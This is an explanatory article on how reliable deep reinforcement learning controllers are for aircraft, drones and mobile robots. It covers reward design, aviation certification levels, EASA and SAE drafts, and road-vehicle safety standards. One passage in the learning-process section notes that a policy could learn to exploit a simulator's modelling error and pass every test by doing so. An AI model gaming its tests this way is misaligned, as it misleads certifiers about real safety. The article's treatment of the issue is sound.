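# How reliable deep reinforcement learning policies are in aerospace and robot navigation

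## What a deep reinforcement learning policy is and what reliability means for it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights, to turn a machine's sensor readings into motor commands. Researchers have used it to fly aircraft, steer drones and guide wheeled and legged robots. Most training takes place in simulation, where crashes don't damage real machines.

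The resulting controllers often perform well on average. But an aviation authority or a warehouse operator needs to know how often the controller will cause harm and under which conditions, which average performance does not show.

### A robot that must reach a goal

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated delivery vehicle as its running example. The vehicle has two independently driven wheels and must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It may cross the eight unsafe zones in its surroundings, but time spent inside them puts its cargo at risk. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

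OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, defines a *state* as a complete description of the world at one moment. Here the state consists of the positions of the vehicle, goal, zones and obstacle, and the energy left. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the controller, in this case 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the zones and the obstacle, spaced evenly around the vehicle. The readings don't include the remaining energy, so the controller cannot speed up or abandon the goal in response to a low battery.

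An *action* is what the controller outputs at each time step, here a speed command for each of the left and right wheels. The *policy* is the function that maps observations to actions, which in deep reinforcement learning is the neural network. After each action, the simulator returns a single number called the *reward*. Imrie and colleagues reward the vehicle in proportion to how much closer it has moved to the goal, with a penalty of 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. An *episode* is one run of the task. During training, it ends when the vehicle reaches the goal, collides or has run for 500 time steps.

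Training tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards in an episode, averaged over everything that varies from one episode to the next:

J = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over random starting positions, disturbances and any randomness in the policy itself. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026), a study of industrial mobile robots, uses a γ of 0.99, ten steps per second and a penalty of 1,000 for a collision. A collision 45 seconds into a run therefore lowers the return counted from the start by only about 11. The learning algorithm also estimates returns from later moments, when the collision is close and the penalty counts almost in full. Discounting therefore weakens the influence of a distant crash on the early decisions that led to it, but does not erase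 the penalty.

### Training in a simulator and freezing the result

At the start of training the weights are random and the vehicle drives badly. The simulator runs many episodes, and the algorithm uses the recorded observations, actions and rewards to change the weights. Imrie and colleagues chose a method that trains two networks together, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the return that will follow a given action in a given situation. The actor is the policy, and the algorithm adjusts its weights to favour actions with higher estimated returns. When the results look good enough, engineers stop the updates and install the actor with its weights fixed, as a *frozen policy*.

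The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls such a fixed system "learned" AI and a system that continues to change in service "learning" AI. Engineers can examine a fixed policy before it enters service. If the developer retrains it on data from operation, the new version has to go through safety assurance again.

The policy that training produces depends partly on chance, because random numbers set the network's initial weights, the layout of each episode and the exploratory variations in the robot's actions. A *seed* is the number that fixes all these random choices, and two training runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks. Reliability is therefore a property of one trained network with fixed weights, and evidence about that network does not necessarily apply to another trained the same way.

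Most machine learning in commercial use is supervised. People supply examples with the right answer attached, such as photographs labelled "pedestrian", and the network learns to reproduce those answers. *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (Barto and Dietterich, 2004) explains why reinforcement learning is a different problem. The program receives only a score for the action it took, without being told which action was correct, so it has to try worse actions to find out that they are worse. Its own choices also determine what data it sees. For example, a vehicle that has learned to keep well clear of obstacles rarely comes near one again, so its later training contains little about how to get away from one.

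The same dependence continues after deployment because a policy works in a *closed loop*, where each action changes the next observation. By contrast, an image classifier's error on one photograph does not affect the next photograph. A slight steering error brings a robot to a place it would not otherwise have reached, where its next action may be worse, and small errors can build up into a collision. A test that checks outputs one at a time will miss this buildup.

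A policy can also fail because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use, such as a wet floor, a heavier load or a noisier sensor. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), written by a committee of US experts, warns that a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs beyond the coverage of its training data, and that existing methods have difficulty recognising such inputs. Developers commonly respond by training on more varied conditions. *X-Nav* (2025), which trains wheeled and four-legged robots to navigate, randomises floor friction and body mass for every simulated episode and occasionally shoves the four-legged robots. This helps with the kinds of variation that the developers anticipated.

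### Reliability and its neighbours

For a policy, *reliability* is the probability that no unsafe event occurs over a stated exposure within a stated operational design domain. A reliability figure is meaningful only when all three are specified. The unsafe event might be a collision or entry into forbidden airspace, and the exposure might be one mission or a thousand flight hours. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions for which the designers intend the system. In an example from the National Academies, a driverless car with a restricted domain might operate only in daylight on dry motorways. Its collision rate there is not evidence of its reliability in rain at night.

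*Success rate* is the measure most easily confused with reliability. Imrie and colleagues ran their trained vehicle through 1,000 random trials. It reached the goal with energy left in 60.2% of them and collided in about 7.6%. In the remaining third, it ran out of energy without colliding. Its reliability against collision was therefore about 92% per mission, far above its success rate. If missions are independent, the chance of avoiding a collision falls to about 46% over ten missions.

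These results vary with the test conditions and with chance. In a second set of 500 random trials, the same network collided in 5.4%. In 250 trials that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle, it collided in 7.6%, and its average time in unsafe zones rose from about 15.5 to 23.5 steps. With only 27 and 19 collisions in the two sets, there are too few to establish that starting near the obstacle makes a collision more likely. The longer time in unsafe zones is a clearer sign of risk, which the random trials had not shown.

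*Robustness* describes how little a policy's performance changes when conditions change. A robot that collides in 5% of its missions on every kind of floor is robust but unreliable. One that never collides on dry concrete but often fails on wet tiles is not robust, though it is reliable if it is used only on dry concrete.

None of these measures accounts for how bad an event is. The National Academies define safety risk as a function of the frequency and severity of harm, so a safety assessment needs separate figures for a scraped bumper and an injured bystander. The failure rates that aviation authorities require also depend on severity.

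### How average return hides crashes

*Average return* combines speed, smoothness, arrival and collisions in one number, and a gain in one can pay for a loss in another. Suppose training has produced two policies for the same robot. Policy A takes a wide path round the obstacle, always arrives, and earns a return of 80. Policy B cuts close to it. B is quicker and earns 100 in 99% of episodes, but in the remaining 1% it crashes and scores −500. Its average return is

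0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−500) = 99 − 5 = 94.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 80 | 94 |
| Success rate | 100% | 99% |
| Chance of no crash in 100 independent episodes | 100% | 37% |

An algorithm that maximises average return correctly chooses B, because B is the better policy under the given reward. With a penalty of 500, B has the higher average return as long as it crashes in fewer than one episode in 30. At the present crash rate, A has the higher average return only if the penalty P makes 99 − 0.01P less than 80, so the designer would have to set P above 1,900.

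The penalty has to be larger when crashes are rarer. For a crash probability q, the threshold is 20/q − 100, or about 20 million at one crash in a million episodes. A thousand test episodes of such a policy would very probably contain no crash, so the policy's measured average would be 100.

Published reward functions for navigation contain penalties no larger than B can absorb. *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) uses the same figures as the example, 100 for reaching an intermediate goal and −500 for a collision. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* gives 2,000 for arrival and deducts 1,000 for a collision, and *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026) has the same ratio, with 100 and 50. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025) gives 2,000 for arrival and deducts only 200 for a collision. On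 those two terms alone, a policy that crashed in nine episodes out of ten and arrived in the other would still score higher than one that stayed where it was. A high return is therefore not evidence of few collisions. The figures do not prove that the robots are dangerous, since each function has other terms and a bump at walking pace is minor.

The consequences are more serious for road vehicles. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined reward functions from research on driverless cars, including nine that could be analysed in detail. Seven of the nine gave a higher return to a drive that ended in a crash halfway to the destination than to a car that never left its parking space. The paper then calculated how often a car could crash under each function before staying parked scored better. Even under the strictest function, a car could crash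 about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States, by a rough estimate, and still score better than a parked car. One of the nine functions came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

A very large collision penalty can teach the policy to stand still, because early in training almost every attempt to move ends in a collision. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest starting from a policy that already drives tolerably, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as driving improves. Conversely, if every time step is penalized and a crash ends the episode, crashing at once can give the highest total reward. For this reason, *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), which studies a mobile robot that must avoid obstacles, avoids rewards between −1 and 0.

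Designers therefore choose penalties largely by what makes learning work. All eight research teams that described their procedure to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the behaviour looked satisfactory. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also found no road-vehicle safety standard that defines safety in a form a reward function could use.

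A cleaner approach is the constrained formulation, which Imrie and colleagues describe. It leaves safety out of the return and counts it as a separate cost, which the algorithm keeps below a limit while maximising return. If the cost is 1 for a crash and a crash ends the episode, the average undiscounted cost equals the probability of a crash, so the limit applies directly to that probability. Averages can still mislead. The delivery vehicle, for example, was required to spend no more than 20 time steps in an unsafe zone. Imrie and colleagues judged the first 1,000 trials satisfactory because the average was 15.94, but a large share of those missions could have spent well over 20 steps there.

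### Benchmark scores, field performance and assurance

Claims about how well a policy works rest on three kinds of evidence, and a good result in one does not imply a good result in another.

A *benchmark score* is a policy's result on a fixed set of test tasks, usually simulated. It is most often a success rate or an average return. Benchmark scores allow a fair comparison between methods because every method is tested on the same tasks, but they may not reflect how a policy performs in a real operating domain.

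*Field performance* is a system's record in actual use, such as the distance driven per collision. It reflects conditions that no simulator included, but it also depends on how difficult those conditions were and who was supervising. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report the miles driven between disengagements, when the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that a cautious safety driver lowers that figure while preventing collisions.

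*Assurance* is the justification, prepared before a system enters service and maintained afterwards, for considering its risks acceptable. It draws on tests, field records, design analysis, mathematical proof and independent safeguards. A National Academies committee compared assurance with benchmark practice in image recognition, where an error rate of 5% on a well-known test counted as excellent. Critical subsystems may have to show failure rates below one in a billion. The two figures measure different things, since one mislabelled image need not cause an accident, but the committee considered the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone.

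## What aircraft certification demands

The failure rate of one in a billion comes from the rules for large passenger aeroplanes. An authority must approve the design of such an aeroplane before it enters service. This is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Neither authority approves software separately from the aeroplane. The manufacturer identifies the functions the aeroplane must perform, works out how serious the failure of each one could be, and uses this to determine how rigorously engineers must develop each component.

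Suppose a manufacturer wants a trained policy to control the flare, when an aeroplane raises its nose just above the runway to soften the touchdown. The policy would take the height, speed and pitch angle as inputs and move the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that tilts the nose up or down.

### From hazard to probability target

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the ways a function could fail, whatever the cause, and judge what each failure would do to the aeroplane and the people in it. For example, if the flare function switches itself off at 300 metres with a warning, the pilots can land by hand with some extra work. If it pushes the nose down at 10 metres, they have no time to correct it and the aeroplane hits the runway.

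The main system safety rule for large aeroplanes is numbered 25.1309 in both the US and Europe. Its accompanying guidance sorts failures into five severity classes, each with a maximum average probability. The last column of the table gives the usual design assurance level (DAL), a grade for how rigorously engineers must develop the function.

| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | DAL |
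|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few occupants, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

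The nose-down command is catastrophic, so its limit is 10⁻⁹. That number comes from a rough calculation. Large aeroplanes used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them:

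10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. At the limit of one failure per billion flight hours, the fleet would average 0.09 failures of a given kind, so most such fleets would never have one. Testing alone cannot demonstrate a rate this low in any practical time.

The manufacturer must also show that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe, so one flare computer would not be enough.

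### What a design assurance level grades

Suppose a hardware fault makes a flare computer send a dangerous command about once in 100,000 hours. The manufacturer installs two computers, arranged so that the aeroplane is in danger only if both fail in the same hour. If the faults are independent, the probability of both occurring in a given hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the limit. ARP4761, a guideline from the standards body SAE International, describes how to organise such calculations in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to combinations of smaller faults.

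Multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant computers does not work for design errors, because every copy of the software contains the same ones. Two computers running the same frozen policy on the same sensor readings would both wrongly push the nose down at the same moment. Engineers also have no table of failure rates for design errors, as they do for valves and circuit boards.

Authorities therefore accept evidence of how the system was developed instead. ARP4754, SAE's guideline on developing aircraft systems, links the severity of a failure to a development assurance level (DAL), which determines how much the developer must do to prevent and find mistakes. For software, DO-178C, a standard from the US body RTCA, sets 71 objectives at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. Independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking, is required for 30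 objectives at level A but only two at level D.

A DAL is a grade for the development work, so a long run of successful simulated landings would not by itself earn a trained policy one. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and that safety engineers may not use it as one in a fault tree. Developers of level A flare software have met all 71 objectives, but nobody has measured its failure rate at less than one in a billion hours. Confidence in the method rests largely on the good service record of software developed this way.

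A developer can sometimes lower the level of one component by adding another. Under ARP4754, if a catastrophe requires errors in two independently developed components, one may be at level A and the other as low as C, provided that the second cannot cause anything worse than a major failure alone. Alternatively, both may be at B. With the first option, a learned policy at level C could run under a conventional monitor at level A, an arrangement known as runtime assurance.

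### From requirement to code

Under DO-178C, engineers connect the purpose of the software to its individual lines of code in several stages. For a conventional flare controller, the system requirement might be that the aeroplane touches down while descending at less than two metres per second. Engineers turn this into high-level software requirements, such as a formula for the pitch command at each height. They then write low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, such as starting the flare if the height is below 15 metres and the height sensor is valid. A programmer writes this as a single conditional statement.

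*Traceability* means the developer records these links in both directions, so that they can be followed down to check that the software implements every requirement and up from any line of code to find why it exists. If a line has no requirement above it, the developer must remove or account for it, because it might do something nobody intended.

The developer then writes tests from the requirements and measures *structural coverage*, the share of the code's structure that those tests exercise. The measure becomes stricter as the level rises. At level C, the tests must run every statement, and a single test with a low height and a valid sensor would run the statement that starts the flare. Level B adds decision coverage, so another test must leave the flare switched off. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three tests here:

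| Height below 15 m | Sensor valid | Flare starts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No |

Measuring code coverage is mainly useful for finding code that the requirement-based tests never reached, which may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function. Full coverage does not prove that the program is correct.

### Where the chain breaks for a neural network

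*SAE AIR6988* (2021), known as the statement of concerns, compares existing aerospace standards with the way developers build machine-learning systems. SAE International wrote it with EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards. The two organisations summarised its argument in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA on the standard they are now drafting. Conventional certification assumes that engineers work from explicit knowledge, that people design software others can read and audit, and that source code traces back to requirements. Training a network on data does not fully meet any of these assumptions.

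The program that runs the flare policy, for example, is short and contains almost no decisions. It multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this for the next layer. A first layer of 256 units that took in the delivery vehicle's 48 range readings would have 12,288 weights. No requirement corresponds to any single weight, so requirements can be traced only to the network as a whole.

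Coverage fails for a related reason. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can give 100% coverage. A conventional program may have a separate branch for a gust at five metres during landing, and somebody has to test that branch. A neural network's response to the gust depends on the values of its weights, which coverage does not examine.

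Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, also point to distribution shift and the move from training to flight. Developers train a network on powerful computers but run it on small airborne ones, where differences in arithmetic or software can change its outputs.

The manufacturer of the flare policy can still carry out the earlier stages of certification by assessing hazards, assigning severity classes and setting probability targets. It can also follow DO-178C to develop the short program that does the multiplication. SAE and EUROCAE therefore limit their new standard to the trained model and the processing of its input data, which together they call a machine learning constituent. The existing standards still cover everything else.

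In their draft, SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but they also define safety for machine learning in terms of performance thresholds and accepted errors. A model can therefore be correct in their sense and still give some wrong outputs. This works when the surrounding system can tolerate the errors, for example when a runway detector misses the runway in one image but finds it in the next. But a flare policy that misjudged one landing in 10,000 would far exceed the limit for catastrophic failures, even if it met its performance threshold.

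### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA has proposed *learning assurance* to replace the missing links. This is the set of planned activities a developer uses to justify confidence that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, and that the trained component performs well enough on inputs it has not seen. In an early paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the agency proposed shifting effort towards ensuring that the data are correct and representative, and towards verifying the learning.

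Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements descending on the left and tests rising on the right. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. The steps below are for a supervised network, such as one that finds the runway in camera images. Each step leaves open what a developer would do for the flare policy, which has no set of correct answers to learn from.

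The first step is *requirements management*, in which the developer states what the component must do and defines its operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats this definition as central to learning assurance. For the flare policy, the domain would include ranges of wind, aircraft weight, runway slope and sensor error. This step also applies to reinforcement learning because it doesn't need labelled data.

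*Data management* is harder to carry over to reinforcement learning. The developer of the runway detector collects images, labels them and divides them into training, validation and test sets. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe EASA objectives that require the developer to define data quality, including completeness and correct labelling, and to verify the data against that definition. A reinforcement learning algorithm starts without such a dataset, because the policy generates its own experience in the simulator as it trains. Early records may be mostly crashes and later ones mostly smooth landings, so checking whether they resemble airline operations would reveal little about the policy's quality.

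A developer would instead have to examine the sources of the experience: the simulator, the range of starting positions and disturbances, and the reward. The reward is the closest thing to a label, but even a correctly implemented reward can favour a policy that crashes, such as policy B in the earlier comparison.

In *learning process management*, the developer chooses the network, training algorithm and performance measures, and identifies the training software and hardware. The runway team and the flare team can both do this, though the flare team has more to record, including the reward, discount factor and seeds. EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the fixed model that will fly. This is harder with reinforcement learning, because the same simulator often supplies both the training and the test landings. If the simulator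 models the air close to the ground incorrectly, the policy could learn to exploit the error and pass every test by doing so.

*Model training* comes next. The runway team uses the validation images to compare candidate networks. The flare team compares policies in simulated landings. Because the training result depends on the random seed, the flare team must trace the chosen policy back to the run that produced it.

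The most serious mismatch is in *learning process verification*. Here the developer tests the finished model on data kept separate from training and, under one EASA objective, gives a quantified bound on how well it will generalise. A simple bound of this kind is Hoeffding's inequality. With n independent test examples, the true error rate is, with confidence 1 − δ, no greater than

measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

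If the runway detector is wrong on 2% of 10,000 independent images, then with 99% confidence its true error rate is at most about 3.5%. This bound applies only to images drawn from the same distribution as the test set.

Recorded landings cannot show how the flare policy would perform, because their observations followed from the recorded pilot's actions. The policy would have acted differently and received different observations, so the team has to run it in a closed loop. If a flare lasts seven seconds at 20 steps per second, 10,000 simulated landings contain 1.4 million observations but only 10,000 independent trials. A statistical bound on the failure rate from these trials covers only landings in the simulator, and the team needs separate evidence that the simulator represents the real aeroplane.

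In *model implementation*, engineers convert the trained model into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing machine vision for aircraft, treats preserving the performance guarantees through this conversion as fundamental. For the detector, engineers can run the original and converted models on the same images and compare the outputs. Engineers learn less from comparing outputs on fixed inputs for the flare policy, because small differences in the elevator commands can build up in a closed loop.

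The remaining steps are tests of the converted model on its intended hardware, an independent check of the data and learning work, and verification of the requirements on the complete system. The hardware and system tests suit both supervised and reinforcement learning, but the independent checker of a flare policy would need to review the simulator and reward instead of a labelled dataset.

Some forms of reinforcement learning come closer to EASA's process. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm trains on a fixed log of past actions and their results, so the developer can at least examine the data before training. Developers can also train a policy by trial and error, then use supervised learning to train a second network to imitate it. The second network has a labelled dataset, but the labels show only what the first policy did, so any mistake by that policy would be labelled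 as correct.

EASA also asks for explainability. Bezzecchi and colleagues distinguish the explanations that engineers and certifiers need to investigate the model's behaviour from those that pilots need in flight. If the developer cannot fully explain the model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures.

### Which documents cover reinforcement learning

EASA's first published guidance covered systems that leave people in charge. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes its scale for how independently a system can act. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems may take decisions and act automatically under human oversight. Level 3 systems, called advanced automation, may operate with limited or no human intervention in real time. A system's level is separate from its DAL, which depends on the consequences of failure.

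The process described above comes mainly from Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, a non-binding set of objectives for levels 1 and 2 published in March 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA said that it would at first accept only components trained offline by supervised learning, and none containing items at DAL A or B. It also does not allow a lower DAL merely because the network is part of a larger system. The flare policy would therefore be ineligible because of both its training method and its criticality. A manufacturer could address the criticality with an independent monitor, but the training method would still exclude the policy.

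EASA published its first proposed regulation on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It again concerns levels 1 and 2. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, its technical scope is supervised learning and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data). EASA intends to extend the framework to reinforcement learning later. The terms of reference for this rulemaking, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, state that the work builds on the Issue 02 guidance, which did not fully address reinforcement learning.

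AVweb reported that comments on the proposal had closed in March and that, as of 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet published its responses. The agency had also not yet issued a second proposal, originally planned for 2026, which is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

The industry standard, which SAE and EUROCAE are writing jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324, is narrower. Their August 2025 draft covers supervised models that do not change after deployment, up to DAL C, in crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Developers cannot use the standard for a component if the hazard assessment leads to a higher level. The committee has left reinforcement learning and other methods to a second issue, for which it gave no date.

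SAE and EUROCAE were then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments until mid-September 2025. The work has taken longer than planned, and an undated list of deliverables in EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* still shows ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The same list includes a report, due on 30 June 2027, that is meant to identify the gaps in ED-324 for reinforcement learning. Requirements that a developer could follow would therefore presumably come later.

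Only Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper brings reinforcement learning into scope. EASA (2026) released this draft in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August, so it is not final guidance, nor is it a regulation. The draft also adds level 3 automation and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge. EASA's announcement mentions reinforcement learning but doesn't explain what a developer must show.

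An unofficial account of its opening chapters, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes a possible answer to the traceability problem. Instead of tracing an output to a requirement, EASA lets the developer show that the system acted within its operating domain, the conditions it was declared able to handle. This limits where a policy may be used, but a policy can still fail inside its domain, as the delivery vehicle did. The blogger also reports that EASA would lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures, so the flare policy could not benefit.

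| Document | Status | Learning methods | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, March 2024 | Mainly offline supervised | Levels 1 and 2; initially no DAL A or B |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed regulation, November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised | Levels 1 and 2 |
| SAE International and EUROCAE ED-324/ARP6983, issue 1 | Draft | Supervised, fixed after training | Up to DAL C |
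| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Consultation draft, June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds level 3 |

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has not written a comparable set of objectives. In its 2024 roadmap, it plans to keep the existing requirements and methods except where they prove inadequate. Its rules already require aircraft systems to perform their intended function and introduce no unacceptable hazard. These rules apply to a neural network as to any other component, and engineers assign its DAL in the usual way. However, the FAA acknowledges that conventional assurance assumes the designer can explain every aspect of the design. It intends to start with learned systems in lower-risk uses and adapt its methods as experience grows.

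Applicants and the FAA agree on the details in an issue paper, which records how a particular project will show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project at Collins Aerospace. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. A bad suggestion has little effect because the pilot decides whether to follow it, so the function is at DAL D. Collins submitted test results and descriptions of the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out an acceptable means of compliance.

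This is a precedent, but for an easy case. DO-178C has no structural coverage objectives at level D and does not require the developer to trace source code to low-level requirements, so two of the broken links do not matter. The older algorithm can also provide reference answers for the network. Similar reasoning applies to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, where researchers have used networks to compress a large table of advice. The flare policy would be at level A, and no table or algorithm defines the right action for it in every situation.

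The FAA research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) supports larger changes than the roadmap does. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and concludes that assurance methods must advance significantly before AI can go into safety-critical systems. The project reviewed verification methods, runtime assurance and plans for handling failures in flight. It ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so it predates the latest European drafts.

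### Drones and uncrewed spacecraft

Most small drones need no such approval. The European Union divides drone operations into three categories. In the *open* category, operators fly low-risk missions without prior authorisation, within fixed limits on weight, height and distance from people. In the *specific* category, the operator usually assesses the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the authority asks for stronger evidence as that risk increases. A learned policy that inspects a pipeline in an unpopulated area may face much lighter requirements than the same policy over a city. The *certified* category, for operations such as carrying passengers, is regulated much like conventional aviation. In the United States, drones under 25 kilograms can fly commercially without an airworthiness certificate if the operator follows restrictions such as keeping the drone in sight.

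Uncrewed spacecraft have no equivalent of an aeroplane's design approval. The FAA licenses commercial launches and re-entries to protect the public, and generally limits expected public casualties to one in 10,000 launches. This licence does not certify the software that steers a satellite in orbit. For its own missions, NASA classifies software by use and sets stricter engineering requirements for crewed spacecraft than for uncrewed ones. The agency or company that owns an uncrewed spacecraft therefore has considerable freedom to risk losing it to an untested policy.

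## What driverless vehicles and mobile robots must show

Makers of driverless cars and mobile robots have no equivalent of the 71 objectives in DO-178C. In most large markets, an authority judges a car manufacturer's own argument about its product. Manufacturers of warehouse robots mostly assess their own products, and a simple emergency stop usually protects people even if the navigation software makes a mistake. A learned policy can therefore enter service more easily on the ground than in the air.

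A driverless vehicle can crash without any fault in its sensors or computer. Suppose a delivery van's planner, the component that chooses its path and speed, is a frozen policy trained in simulation. A lorry stands at the kerb with a ladder sticking out two metres beyond its tail. The van's cameras and laser scanner register the ladder correctly, and the computer runs the network exactly as the developers installed it. But every lorry in the simulator had a flat back, so the planner pulls in behind this one as if the space were empty, and the ladder goes through the windscreen.

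### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on something an assessor can examine. One small part of the van's safety case might look like this:

- **Claim:** the van does not hit loads that project from parked vehicles in its operational design domain.
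- **Argument:** the developers identified the kinds of projecting load found on those streets, and the planner keeps clear of each kind.
- **Evidence:** a survey of the streets, simulated encounters with ladders, pipes and planks, and a sample of the same encounters on a test track.

An assessor then looks for gaps. The survey may have missed a type of load, or the simulated ladder may reflect laser light differently from a real one. The manufacturer can add more evidence or narrow its claim, for example by keeping the van away from building sites.

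Whoever writes a safety case also has to justify the choice of evidence, which an aircraft software developer does not. This suits reinforcement learning, which has no established list of objectives, but the result then depends heavily on whether the assessor notices what the manufacturer overlooked. For example, if nobody had thought of projecting loads, the van's safety case could have looked complete without them.

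### How the road-vehicle standards divide the work

*ISO 26262*, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily a driver could prevent it. The resulting automotive safety integrity level, the counterpart of an aircraft DAL, runs from A to D, with D the strictest. Level D also has a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour.

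Engineers following ISO 26262 would protect the van against a memory error that corrupts the planner's weights or a laser scanner that loses power, but neither protection would have prevented the crash into the ladder.

*ISO 21448* (2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault, a field known as the safety of the intended functionality. It describes such a hazard as a combination of a design weakness and a triggering condition that exposes it. Here the weakness is the planner's poor response to projecting loads, and the trigger is the ladder. Most failures of trained policies belong in this class, because the network correctly computes the policy it learned. The boundary with ISO 26262 is not perfectly sharp, because the same crash could also result from a fault, such as a programming mistake made while converting the network for the van's computer.

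ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Before the crash, the scenario with the ladder was hazardous and unknown. Engineers try to find such scenarios by analysing the design, studying accidents and driving in varied conditions. Once they know about the ladder, they can retrain the planner, restrict the van's domain or add an independent check on clearance, and test whether the change worked. Retraining is the least predictable remedy because it changes the network's weights and could make the planner worse at something it used to do well. The manufacturer must also argue that the remaining unknown scenarios pose an acceptably low risk, which is much harder than fixing a known one.

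*ISO/PAS 8800* (2024) applies the ideas of both standards to AI in road vehicles and covers safety requirements for the AI component, the data used to develop it, testing, and monitoring in service. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish with less international agreement than a full standard requires. An assessor could reasonably ask why the van's training scenarios contained only flat-backed lorries, and the explanation is in the simulator's scenario generator.

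*UL 4600*, a US standard first published in 2020, addresses the safety case for an autonomous product as a whole. It lists many topics the developer must consider and common mistakes to avoid. It also requires an independent assessment and measurements in service that could prove a claim wrong. For the van, one such measurement might be how often it passes within half a metre of an object. If this happens far more often than the safety case predicted, the manufacturer has to revise the argument, ideally before anyone is hurt. UL 4600 sets no maximum accident rate, so the manufacturer has to justify one.

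### The UN regulation on automated driving

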